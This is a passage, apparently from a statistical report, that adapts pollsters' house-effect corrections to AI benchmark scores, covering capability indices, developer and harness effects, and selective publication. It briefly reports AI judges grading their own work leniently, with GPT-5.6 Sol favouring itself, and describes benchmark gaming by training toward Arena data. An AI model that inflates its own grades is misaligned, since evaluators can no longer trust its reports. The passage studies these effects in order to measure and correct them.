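Before an election, a forecaster therefore has to assume something about the house effects, usually that they sum to zero, so that pollsters are right on average. Jackman assumed this in a pre-election version of his paper, and the election result showed that the assumption was wrong. The house effects averaged −2.8 points, so assuming they summed to zero would have put the Coalition just behind on election day, at about 49.9%, when it won with 52.7%.

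The assumption would also have led to wrong estimates of individual firms' biases. Galaxy, the most accurate, would have seemed to lean almost three points towards the Coalition, and Newspoll, which underestimated the Coalition by nearly three points, would have seemed unbiased. The differences between firms would still have been correct, because c cancels out when one house effect is subtracted from another. Galaxy's results are 5.8 points above ANU/ninemsn's under either assumption.

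A forecaster can also carry over house effects from the previous election, whose result is known. Jackman recommended this for the next Australian campaign. It works only if the firms keep their methods and those methods keep producing the same bias. Without a trusted measurement, an analyst of benchmark scores would have to make a similar assumption.

### Silver Bulletin's loop

Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin publishes averages throughout a campaign, so it can't compare polls with the election result. It first draws a smooth curve through the polls, giving the most weight at each point to polls close in time. It then measures how far each firm's polls lie from the curve on average and corrects them for part of that gap. It redraws the curve through the corrected polls and measures the gaps again, repeating these steps until the results stop improving.

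One pass isn't enough, because the first curve contains the biases it is used to estimate. Suppose a candidate's true lead doesn't change over two weeks. Firm X polls in both weeks and finds a lead of 2 points each time. Firm Y polls only in the first week and finds 6 points, and firm Z polls only in the second and finds 2. The raw average drops from 4 points to 2 only because Y stopped polling.

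Compared with these averages, X's house effect is −1, Y's is +2 and Z's is 0. Subtracting them and averaging again gives the second row of the table, and the later rows repeat the procedure. (For simplicity, this version removes the whole gap each time.)

| Average | Week 1 | Week 2 | False drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After one pass | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| After two passes | 3.25 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
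| After three passes | 3.125 | 2.875 | 0.25 |

Each pass halves the false drop, and both averages approach 3. The loop removes changes that come only from a different mix of pollsters, but it can't find the right level. If X and Z are unbiased, the true lead is 2 points, but the loop settles on 3 because it began with an average that counted every poll equally. If X's polls counted three times as much as the others, it would settle on 2.5.

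Silver Bulletin uses weights of this kind to choose the level. Firms with higher ratings have more influence on what it calls "true north", the average towards which it adjusts the other polls. The ratings depend partly on a firm's past accuracy, so old election results indirectly help to set the level. The ratings also depend on whether the firm belongs to professional bodies that promote transparency. The January 2026 ratings cover more than 500 pollsters, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026).

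This assumes that the firms with the best records have little bias as a group in the current election. The six closest Senate races of November 2026 offer some support. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five firms' final polls with the results. The New York Times/Siena poll, one of Silver Bulletin's top three, was closest, with an average error of 2.1 points on the margin between the candidates. Emerson was furthest off, at 7.15 points. But Emerson had polled only four of the six races, and a handful of races is weak evidence of a firm's long-run accuracy.

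Choosing good reference firms does not remove a bias that all pollsters share. For example, Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that national polls in the last three weeks of the 2026 campaign had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points, while the party was on course to win by about 14.

A poll's influence also depends on its age and sample size. Under Jackman's precision weighting, doubling the sample doubles the weight. Silver Bulletin has found that sample size matters less in practice than in theory, and each extra respondent adds less weight than the last in its average. It also caps the total weight of any one firm, so a firm that polls every day soon reaches the cap and its polls then share that weight. Without this cap, the most prolific firm would pull the average towards its own results, and its house effect would look smaller than it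 is.

### Correcting less when there is little data

A gap based on one or two polls may be mostly luck, so forecasters correct for only part of it. Shrinkage means pulling an estimate based on few data towards a prior value, and less so as data accumulate. The formula is a precision-weighted average again, this time of the prior value and the observed gap:

house effect = (prior / τ² + gap / s²) / (1 / τ² + 1 / s²)

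The prior is the lean the forecaster expects before seeing any of the firm's polls, usually zero. τ is the standard deviation of house effects across firms, and s is the standard error of the observed gap. With a prior of zero, the formula simplifies to the gap multiplied by τ² / (τ² + s²).

*Hierarchical Models*, a textbook chapter on a simplified version of Silver's 2016 forecast, uses a realistic τ of 2.5 points in a simulation. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 3.2 points on the margin between two candidates. If a firm's first poll is 4 points from the curve, the formula corrects for 38% of the gap, or 1.5 points. After ten polls that average 4 points from the curve, s falls to 1.0 and the correction rises to 3.4 points.

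The polling site FiftyPlusOne used a simpler rule of the same form for its 2026 forecast. It subtracted n/(n + 5) of a firm's measured lean, where n is the firm's number of polls. That share was a sixth for a firm with one poll, half for five polls and 91% for 50. The 5 corresponds to the variance of a single poll's noise divided by the variance between firms. This ratio would be 1.6 in the textbook example, so FiftyPlusOne was more cautious, which is sensible if polls vary for reasons other than sampling, as they usually do.

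FiftyPlusOne measured each firm's lean across all the races the firm polled. It then adjusted that lean for each race, but kept only n/(n + 20) of the difference between the firm's lean in that race and its overall lean, where n now counts only the firm's polls of that race. For a firm with two polls of a race, it kept less than a tenth of the difference. The larger constant reflects FiftyPlusOne's view that a firm's lean is mostly the same from race to race. Silver Bulletin also combined national polls with polls of individual races to estimate house effects for its 2026 midterm forecast.

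The gaps on GPQA Diamond were small compared with Donahue's five-point average, so an AI developer's bias probably doesn't carry over from one benchmark to the next in the same way.

For example, Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* (2024) lists pollsters' house effects, after shrinkage, 39 days before the 2024 presidential election. Rasmussen Reports had a house effect of −2.6, meaning that its polls were expected to show Kamala Harris's margin 2.6 points lower than the average poll did. If Rasmussen had Donald Trump ahead by one point, Harris's margin was −1. Subtracting −2.6 gives +1.6, so the forecast treated the poll as a 1.6-point Harris lead. Ipsos leaned toward Harris, with a house effect of +1.9.

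The New York Times/Siena poll had a house effect of just −0.06, so the forecast barely adjusted the poll's results. Such a small house effect isn't independent evidence that the poll was unbiased. As Silver Bulletin acknowledges, highly rated firms have small house effects partly because other firms' polls are compared with theirs.

Silver Bulletin calculates a separate house effect for each candidate's share. YouGov's polls understated Harris by 0.6 points and Trump by 0.5 relative to the average, because more of its respondents were undecided or chose another candidate. These effects almost cancel out in the margin between the two candidates. For polls paid for by campaigns, forecasters start from a prior that the poll favours the sponsor's side.

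### Separate terms for the pollster and its methods

A house effect lumps together everything a firm does. The forecasting model that The Economist used in 2020 and 2024 splits it up. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, describe the model, which predicts the share of a state poll's respondents who support the Democrat, leaving out those who support neither main candidate:

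logit(share) = opinion in the state that day + polling error in the state + pollster effect + mode effect + population effect + noise

The mode is how the firm interviews people, such as by telephone or online. The population is the group it tries to represent, such as all adults, registered voters or likely voters. For a national poll, the model replaces the first two terms with a weighted average over the states. To account for sampling error, the model treats the number of Democratic supporters in the sample as the result of a series of random draws, each with a probability of yielding a Democratic supporter equal to the predicted share.

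The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so adding a fixed amount can never push a share past those limits. An effect of 0.4 raises a share from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only 93%. Benchmark scores have the same limits, so the logit scale would suit them too.

Separate terms for pollster, survey mode and population let the model correct polls from firms with little or no track record. When a new firm publishes an online poll of registered voters, the model can apply adjustments estimated from other online polls and other polls of registered voters. The pollster term covers bias specific to the firm and starts with a prior centered on zero.

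The pollster term can be much larger than the mode term. FiftyPlusOne, which also separates the two, found an average mode effect of less than one point, while some firms leaned by up to six or seven points on the margin. The population effect is also modest, but it can change direction. Moving from registered to likely voters usually helped Republicans in past elections but helped Democrats by one or two points in 2026, so an adjustment copied from earlier years would have made the polls less accurate.

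The 2020 version of The Economist's model also had a term for whether a firm weighted its sample by party. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) explain in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* that without such weighting, a poll can appear to show a change in opinion when only the mix of respondents has changed. The model estimates this bias by comparing firms that weight by party with firms that don't. The 2024 version replaced the weighting term with one for partisan sponsors.

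The random walk in this model runs backwards from election day, starting from a forecast based on economic growth, the president's approval rating and past results. The forecast gives the model some information about support that doesn't come from polls, but this information is too weak to replace an election result. Andrew Gelman, one of the model's designers, wrote in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) that the average bias of national polls was still uncertain by about 2.5 points on election day.

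Adding terms also gives the model more ways to attribute an error to the wrong cause. Han and colleagues reran the model on polls from 2016, when the polls were much better for the Democrats than the economic forecast was. They weakened the model's assumption about how strongly all the states move together, which the forecasters had set by judgement. The model then attributed more of the gap between the polls and the forecast to survey mode and population, although the polls were the same. An estimated mode effect may therefore partly reflect something other than survey mode.

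The firm and mode terms are easiest to separate when the same firm uses several modes and several firms share each mode. In Jackman's data, only one firm polled by internet. Published AI results often have a similar problem, because a developer typically tests its own models with its own harness, and an outside tester uses a different one.

### When a pollster changes its method

All these models assume that a house effect stays constant, at least within a campaign. Jackman asked the five Australian organisations, and they assured him that their procedures hadn't changed. But Roy Morgan switched from face-to-face interviews to the telephone for its last poll, and Jackman applied a single house effect to both kinds of poll.

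If an analyst knows when a pollster changed its method, the model can include a second house effect from that date. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls*, a 2017 blog post, does this for the firm Reid Research, which that year began to conduct a quarter of its interviews online after previously using only landline telephones. The post starts from an existing model similar to Jackman's, in which elections are the readings with no house effect. It then adds a term for each party, applied only to Reid Research's polls from 2017, to measure the effect of the change.

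The new method seemed to raise the National Party's reported vote by about 1.5 points, though the true effect could have been anywhere from zero to three. It lowered Labour's by about one point. It also cut Reid Research's overstatement of the Green vote from about two points to about one.

Measuring the change required assuming that the other pollsters' house effects stayed the same. If all the pollsters had moved online in the same year, the model would have had no stable comparison and could have attributed the shift in their results to a change in public opinion.

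The estimate of a second house effect also starts with very little data. FiftyPlusOne handles gradual change by giving a firm's record from past elections a small influence on the new estimate, and each election counts half as much as the one after it. After an abrupt change, the old record may be useless. AI developers can change the model, the harness and the choice of benchmarks in a single release. If an analyst treated each release as a new method and had one matched pair for it, the n/(n + 5) rule would remove only a sixth of the measured gap.

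## Combining benchmarks on one scale and correcting for who ran the test

In an election campaign, every poll measures support for the same candidates, so a forecaster can subtract one firm's result from another's. AI scores come from many benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may take more ability than 90% on an easy one. To use all the scores, an analyst first has to put the benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI and CAISI both do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that use test-takers' answers to estimate their ability and the questions' difficulty together.

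### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. One equation predicts every score:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's latent capability, which the method infers from all of the model's scores. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. Each benchmark also has its own slope, α. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

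A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better than WeirdML does. But models far above or below that level all score close to 100% or 0% on it, so it can't rank them.

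The fit can compare a model that took only an old benchmark with one that took only a new one, as long as enough other models have taken both benchmarks. Those other models' scores show how much harder the new benchmark is.

The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Software then adjusted these numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

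Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the data equally well, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. So Ho and colleagues chose one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The zero is arbitrary. Jackman had the same fixed-point problem with polls, but it doesn't matter here as long as people only compare models with each other.

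Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. The current scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of these itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly old. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

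The order of models on such a scale is more reliable than the distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a similar equation to 4,605 scores from Epoch AI's public collection to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability falls. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that newer models may have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but by one method the estimated annual price decline shrank from about 53% to about 30%. A correction for developer bias could also change how far ahead the leading model appears to be without changing the ranking.

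The result also depends on which benchmarks are counted separately. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested the effect of duplication by adding four exact copies of a benchmark to a collection covering 354 model configurations. When all benchmarks had equal weight, the copies moved the models by 1.9 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average shift to 0.6 places.

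### CAISI's equation for single questions

CAISI applies the same idea to individual questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the question's difficulty. The equation has no slope, so it assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because difficulty is the only parameter for each question. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts well. When fitting the equation for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI gave five domains equal weight. CAISI publishes scores on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

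The equation requires a record of which questions each model got right. Ho and colleagues used total scores because they didn't have such records for many benchmarks. An analyst who has these records can estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a sample of its questions, as CAISI did for one of DeepSeek V4's scores.

CAISI avoids most differences between testers by running the tests itself. It uses no developers' scores, so developers' bias can't affect the estimate. But this limits the index to what one organisation can test (15 benchmarks and 35 models for the GLM-5.2 report), and CAISI's own house effect remains in every score.

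### Adding the missing terms

Neither equation has a term for who ran the test. An index that used both developers' and independent scores could add three terms, much as The Economist's election model does for pollsters and their methods:

logit(score) = α(C − D) + tester effect + own-model effect + harness effect + noise

The first part is equivalent to Epoch AI's equation, because the logit is the inverse of σ. The tester effect is the house effect of the organisation that ran the test, and it is the same for every model that organisation tests. The own-model effect is separate for each developer and applies only when the developer tests its own model. The harness effect depends on the software and settings used to run the test. All three effects are on the logit scale, so an effect of a given size changes a score less when the score is near 0% or 100%.

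The arithmetic for one developer is easier to follow in percentage points. Suppose developers' scores exceed independent ones by 2 points on average, and the true gaps of individual developers have a standard deviation of 2 around that average. One developer has a single matched pair, with a gap of +5 and a standard error of 3. Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the average for all developers:

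(2/2² + 5/3²) / (1/2² + 1/3²) ≈ 2.9

The analyst would subtract 2.9 points from this developer's other scores. If ten such pairs averaged +5, the standard error would fall to 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the estimate would rise to 4.4. A new developer with no matched pairs would get the average correction of 2 points.

A standard error of 3 is too low for a mixed set of benchmarks, because the individual gaps in Donahue's collection have a standard deviation of about 11 points. At that spread, ten pairs averaging +5 would raise the estimate only from 2.0 to 2.7, and an analyst would need about 120 pairs from one developer to reduce the standard error to one point. Donahue's 194 pairs are enough to estimate an average own-model effect but not a separate one for each company. On GPQA Diamond the gaps vary much less, so a few pairs per developer might be enough, but there is also very little bias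 to remove.

No published index appears to estimate these terms. Epoch AI's fit uses only the scores, not which organisation made each model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and says that adding Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduces the effect, but this does not measure the bias.

Other projects record differences between testers or remove doubtful scores. Zhu labels each score by who produced it but doesn't use the label to estimate capability. Reuel and colleagues only flag large differences between testers, or between one tester's setups. Lin and Lin built their scale from 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks. To check how much inconsistent testing mattered, they removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in how developers had run them. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings on benchmarks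 held out from the fit rose from 0.794 to 0.815. Differences in setup therefore seem to make such a scale slightly worse, although removing the benchmarks also changed the mix.

### Separating a developer's bias from its models' ability

Unlike pollsters, who all measure the same race, developers mostly test their own models. The first row of this invented example shows the results two developers report on one benchmark.

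| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own developer's score | 80% | 76% |
| An outside tester's score | 73% | 75% |
| Gap | +7 | +1 |

From the first row alone, model A may be four points better than B. But A's developer may have added six points more to its own model's score than B's did, in which case B is two points better. More benchmarks wouldn't settle this if the two developers were the only testers. An analyst fitting the data could lower the capability of all of a company's models, raise its own-model effect to compensate, and get nearly the same predictions.

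This is worse than the fixed-point problem in polling, where only the pollsters' average bias is unknown. If developers test only their own models and nobody else tests them, the differences between developers' biases are unknown too.

The outside tester's scores in the second row solve this part of the problem by showing that A's developer favors its own model by six points more than B's developer does. If the outside tester scores both models three points too low, the difference is still six points. But if its harness suits B better than A, part of that difference comes from the tester.

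The equation can produce an estimate even when no outsider has tested a developer's models, but that estimate is unreliable. Five extra points of capability add 0.40 to the logit of a WeirdML score and 1.05 to the logit of an ARC-AGI score, because the slopes differ. A constant own-model effect adds the same amount to both. Software can use this difference to separate ability from bias, but only by assuming that the developer's bias is the same on every benchmark, which is unlikely.

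Developer bias can also be hard to separate from benchmark difficulty, because in Zhu's data the source of a score depends largely on the benchmark. Developers supplied most scores on older tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU, while Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. If every developer adds two points on HellaSwag, the fit underestimates HellaSwag's difficulty. The bias then doesn't distort comparisons between developers, but nobody can measure it. If one developer adds six points and the others add none, part of the excess inflates the capability estimates for that developer's models.

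This matters most for comparing old models with new ones. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks Zhu relied on to link earlier and later generations of models, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. Only 357 of Zhu's 3,796 model-benchmark pairs have more than one score to compare, and some of those scores may be repeats from the same source.

### Testing rivals as well

A developer that tests rivals as well as itself provides better evidence. Suppose model A's developer also ran model B, with the same harness, and got 74%. The outside tester got 75% for B, so the developer is one point stricter than the outsider when it tests somebody else's model. Its lean towards its own model is therefore

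(80 − 74) − (73 − 75) = 8 points.

The gap of +7 for model A is the sum of a tester effect of −1 and an own-model effect of +8. Taking the difference between the two models' scores from the same tester removes that tester's general strictness. Subtracting the outside tester's difference from the developer's then removes the real difference between the models.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific AI agents, uses the same calculation to check AI judges that grade their own work. Two of its three judges are also models under test. One of them, Grok 4.5, favoured itself by a negligible 0.11 points. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the difference between the first and second models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest of the three judges on average, so comparing only the judges' average scores would not have revealed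 its leniency towards itself.

Self-grading doesn't always have such an effect. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.4 graded its own answers and those of eight other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same answers. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4's score was only 0.22 percentage points higher when it graded itself. Grading may leave less room for favouritism on these tasks than on open-ended scientific work. An analyst can't assume that an own-model effect found on one kind of benchmark applies to another.

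The scores for rival models in a launch table help only if the developer ran those models itself. Most of the technical reports that Türkoğlu examined don't meet this condition. The Mistral 7B report does, because the developer ran every comparison model through its own pipeline.

A copied score isn't evidence of how the copying company tests. In Chan's example, the table in Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 Opus used GPT-4 scores from OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks run on both. If an analyst recorded the copied scores as Anthropic's own tests of GPT-4, the two companies' results would match exactly. The match would count in the fit as evidence that OpenAI doesn't inflate its scores, even though Anthropic hadn't tested GPT-4.

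Useful repeat measurements exist, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can run. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on training an open model, lists the source of every score it borrows. For Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25, a set of 30 competition problems, it cites scores of 92.92% from Red Hat AI, 90.36% from Nvidia and 89.48% from Li Auto, a spread of about one problem. GPT-OSS-120B's scores on the Multi-challenge benchmark differ much more, at 58.29% in Nvidia's report and 45.34% on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. An analyst would have to check that each company had actually run the test before using its figure.

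Even a developer that tests its rivals' models has little reason to look for the best prompts and settings for them. The own-model effect includes this difference in effort as well as any deliberate exaggeration.

### When a model is better at some things than others

Measuring capability with a single number means assuming that a better model is better at everything. If a company's models are unusually good at one kind of task, its scores on those tasks will be higher than the equation predicts, just as they would be if the company exaggerated them.

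Ho and colleagues found this pattern when they compared predicted scores with actual ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text and images. They also cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, in which the most important pattern in benchmark scores after general ability was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics, which Burnham named "Claudiness".

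Self-reporting can't explain the SWE-bench Verified result, because Epoch AI ran those tests itself. But suppose Anthropic published only coding scores and outsiders tested its models on everything else. If the models were especially good at coding, Anthropic's published scores would be higher than their general ability predicts. A fit with an own-model effect but no allowance for specialisation would attribute that difference to bias, and the correction would wrongly lower Anthropic's coding scores.

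Zhu's data allow a clearer test of whether companies' models differ in this way. Zhu split the models into two groups by developer and checked whether models with the same estimated capability scored differently on the benchmarks that link the scale. Epoch AI had run three of these benchmarks itself, so developers' reporting couldn't cause a difference on them. The groups differed on the mathematics benchmark OTIS Mock AIME (p = 0.002) and perhaps on GPQA Diamond (p = 0.048), but not on MATH Level 5. The GPQA Diamond result is weak because Zhu ran many such tests. Either real specialisation or training aimed at a particular benchmark could produce this pattern.

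Matched pairs avoid the problem because both scores come from the same model and benchmark. A model's strength in coding raises both scores, so it cancels out when they are compared. An analyst could therefore estimate the own-model effect from matched pairs alone and use the remaining scores only to estimate capability and difficulty. This excludes most of the data from the estimate of bias, but the excluded scores can't be used to distinguish bias from specialisation anyway.

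Another option is to estimate several capabilities for each model. Epoch AI already publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and scores a model in a domain only if it has results from at least two benchmarks there. A model might score 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Strong coding results would then no longer look suspicious in themselves. But separating ability from bias would require independent tests in each domain, and most models have few of those.

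### Whether a better harness counts as bias

A developer may report a higher score than outsiders because it gives its model a better harness. Whether an index should remove that advantage depends on what readers want to know.

Removing the effect of a developer's test setup may be a mistake if the goal is to learn how well a model can work for a customer. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. Any customer could copy this prompt, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what GLM-5.2 can do.

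Models are harder to compare when each uses a different harness, because the difference in scores then includes the engineers' work on the harness. Some of that work could help rival models too, as Nvidia's harness did for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. A harness tuned to one benchmark may also not help with other tasks. A harness's advantage is easier to count as capability if customers can get the harness and it helps on tasks outside the benchmark.

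Epoch AI's index leans towards measuring models at their best, because it keeps the highest score when a model has several on a benchmark from different reasoning settings or hosting companies. This also favours models that testers have run in more ways, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

When a safety filter blocked a prompt to Claude Fable 5, evaluators also had to choose whether to count the task as a failure or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis recorded such fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index. If Opus solved half of them, the choice would change the overall success rate by about four percentage points. A general tester effect can't correct for this, because the choice hardly affects models without such filters.

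The harness effect in the extended equation has the same weakness. On the logit scale, OpenAI's settings raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 3.7 at maximum reasoning effort and by 5.4 at low effort. The increase at high effort was 6.7, but small errors change the logit a lot when a score is as high as 99.9%. In OpenAI's earlier test on the public games, the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 1.4. So each model needs its own harness effect on this scale too.

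Separating the effect of the harness from the developer's bias takes at least two runs per model, one with the developer's harness and one with a standard harness. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor do both runs before a launch and publish both scores. The difference between them would give the harness effect for that model. An analyst could then measure the developer's bias by comparing the developer's own score with the auditor's score on the developer's harness, since the model, benchmark and harness would be the same for both.

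## Correcting for results that were never published

A matched pair shows whether somebody else can reproduce a published score, but not what the developer left out. A developer can try many versions of a model and publish only the best score. It can publish accurate scores, but only on benchmarks that suit its model. It can also run a test and not report it because it dislikes the result. These practices inflate published results by different amounts, and correcting for one may not correct for the others.

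### The best of several attempts

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one once and publishes the highest score. That score is probably too high because of luck, and the same applies when OpenAI reports the best of several effort levels. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the best of ten scores exceeds the variants' true score by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of those errors. The last column of the table shows this excess for a benchmark where repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points.

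| Attempts | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess in points if the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Only noise that differs between attempts matters here. If a benchmark's questions suit the model, they suit all ten variants, so that luck doesn't affect which variant scores highest. The remaining noise can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the six-point spread in gpt-oss's scores on GPQA Diamond also appears between runs of the same setup. Publishing the top of that range instead of the middle would add three points.

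An analyst who knows the number of attempts and the size of the noise can subtract the expected excess from the published score. Developers rarely publish the number of attempts, but a fresh run of the chosen variant also solves the problem, because the noise in that run did not influence the developer's choice. The gap within matched pairs therefore includes the effect of this kind of selection.

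Real variants also differ in ability. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best of n scores exceeds the true score of the average variant by about

E(n) × √(τ² + σ²)

where E(n) is the number in the table's second column. A share σ² / (τ² + σ²) of this excess is luck, and the rest is real. With ten variants, and with τ and σ both at two points, the published score is 4.4 points above the average variant. The developer has found a better variant, but it is only 2.2 points better.

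### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

A dispute about Chatbot Arena concerned how much of such an excess is luck. The site hides the models' names from voters and turns the votes into an Arena score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another wins about 64% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and identified the developers of the unnamed models. Google had 10 private variants in the same period, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Developers could see the scores of their private variants before deciding which one to publish.

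Singh and colleagues also tried this themselves. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

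LMArena's *Our Response to "The Leaderboard Illusion" Writeup* argues that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise, and how much it benefits depends on how much noise there is.

When two models are evenly matched, each vote is like a coin toss, and the standard error of a model's Arena score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. After 1,000 votes this is 11 points, which matches the margins of about ±21 (roughly two standard errors) that Singh and colleagues report for their two copies. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points. Multiplying the standard error by E(n), where n is now the number of variants, gives a rough estimate of the expected bias.

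| Equally good variants tested | Bias after 1,000 votes each | Bias after 3,000 votes each | Bias after 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

LMArena ran its own simulation from real Arena data and found a bias of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table.

Singh and colleagues had published much larger figures from a simulation. In their paper's summary box, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of the normal distribution from which the simulation drew scores, and that this spread determined the result. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping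 developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

The Arena team is right about the size of the bias. The best of 20 variants is 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so a 50-point gain requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise accounts for only 6 to 11 points. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences in how well the variants do with voters.

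A bias of 11 points is still enough to affect the rankings. Four models ranked between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 17 points apart, so 11 points could raise a model two or three places on the leaderboard, and developers advertise their places. Users would not notice the difference, since it means winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%.

A variant that does better with Arena voters also may not be better in general. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Reiter (2025), an outside researcher who had considered Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench the most trustworthy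 leaderboards, suspects that complex benchmarks like these are more meaningful than multiple-choice tests but also easier to game.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that only a few favoured companies knew about. LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024, lets any developer test models privately, and helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

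Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead plans to mark a score as provisional if the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. New votes are free of selection bias. But if LMArena pools them with 3,000 old votes biased by 11 points, the score will still be biased by 6.6 points when LMArena removes the provisional label. Scoring the released model on new votes alone would remove the bias immediately.

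### The most favourable benchmarks

Fresh runs don't help against a developer that chooses which benchmarks to publish, because each published score is correct. Suppose a model is on a par with its rivals overall, but its lead over them varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of five points. If the developer publishes only the better half of a long list of benchmarks, the model appears to lead by

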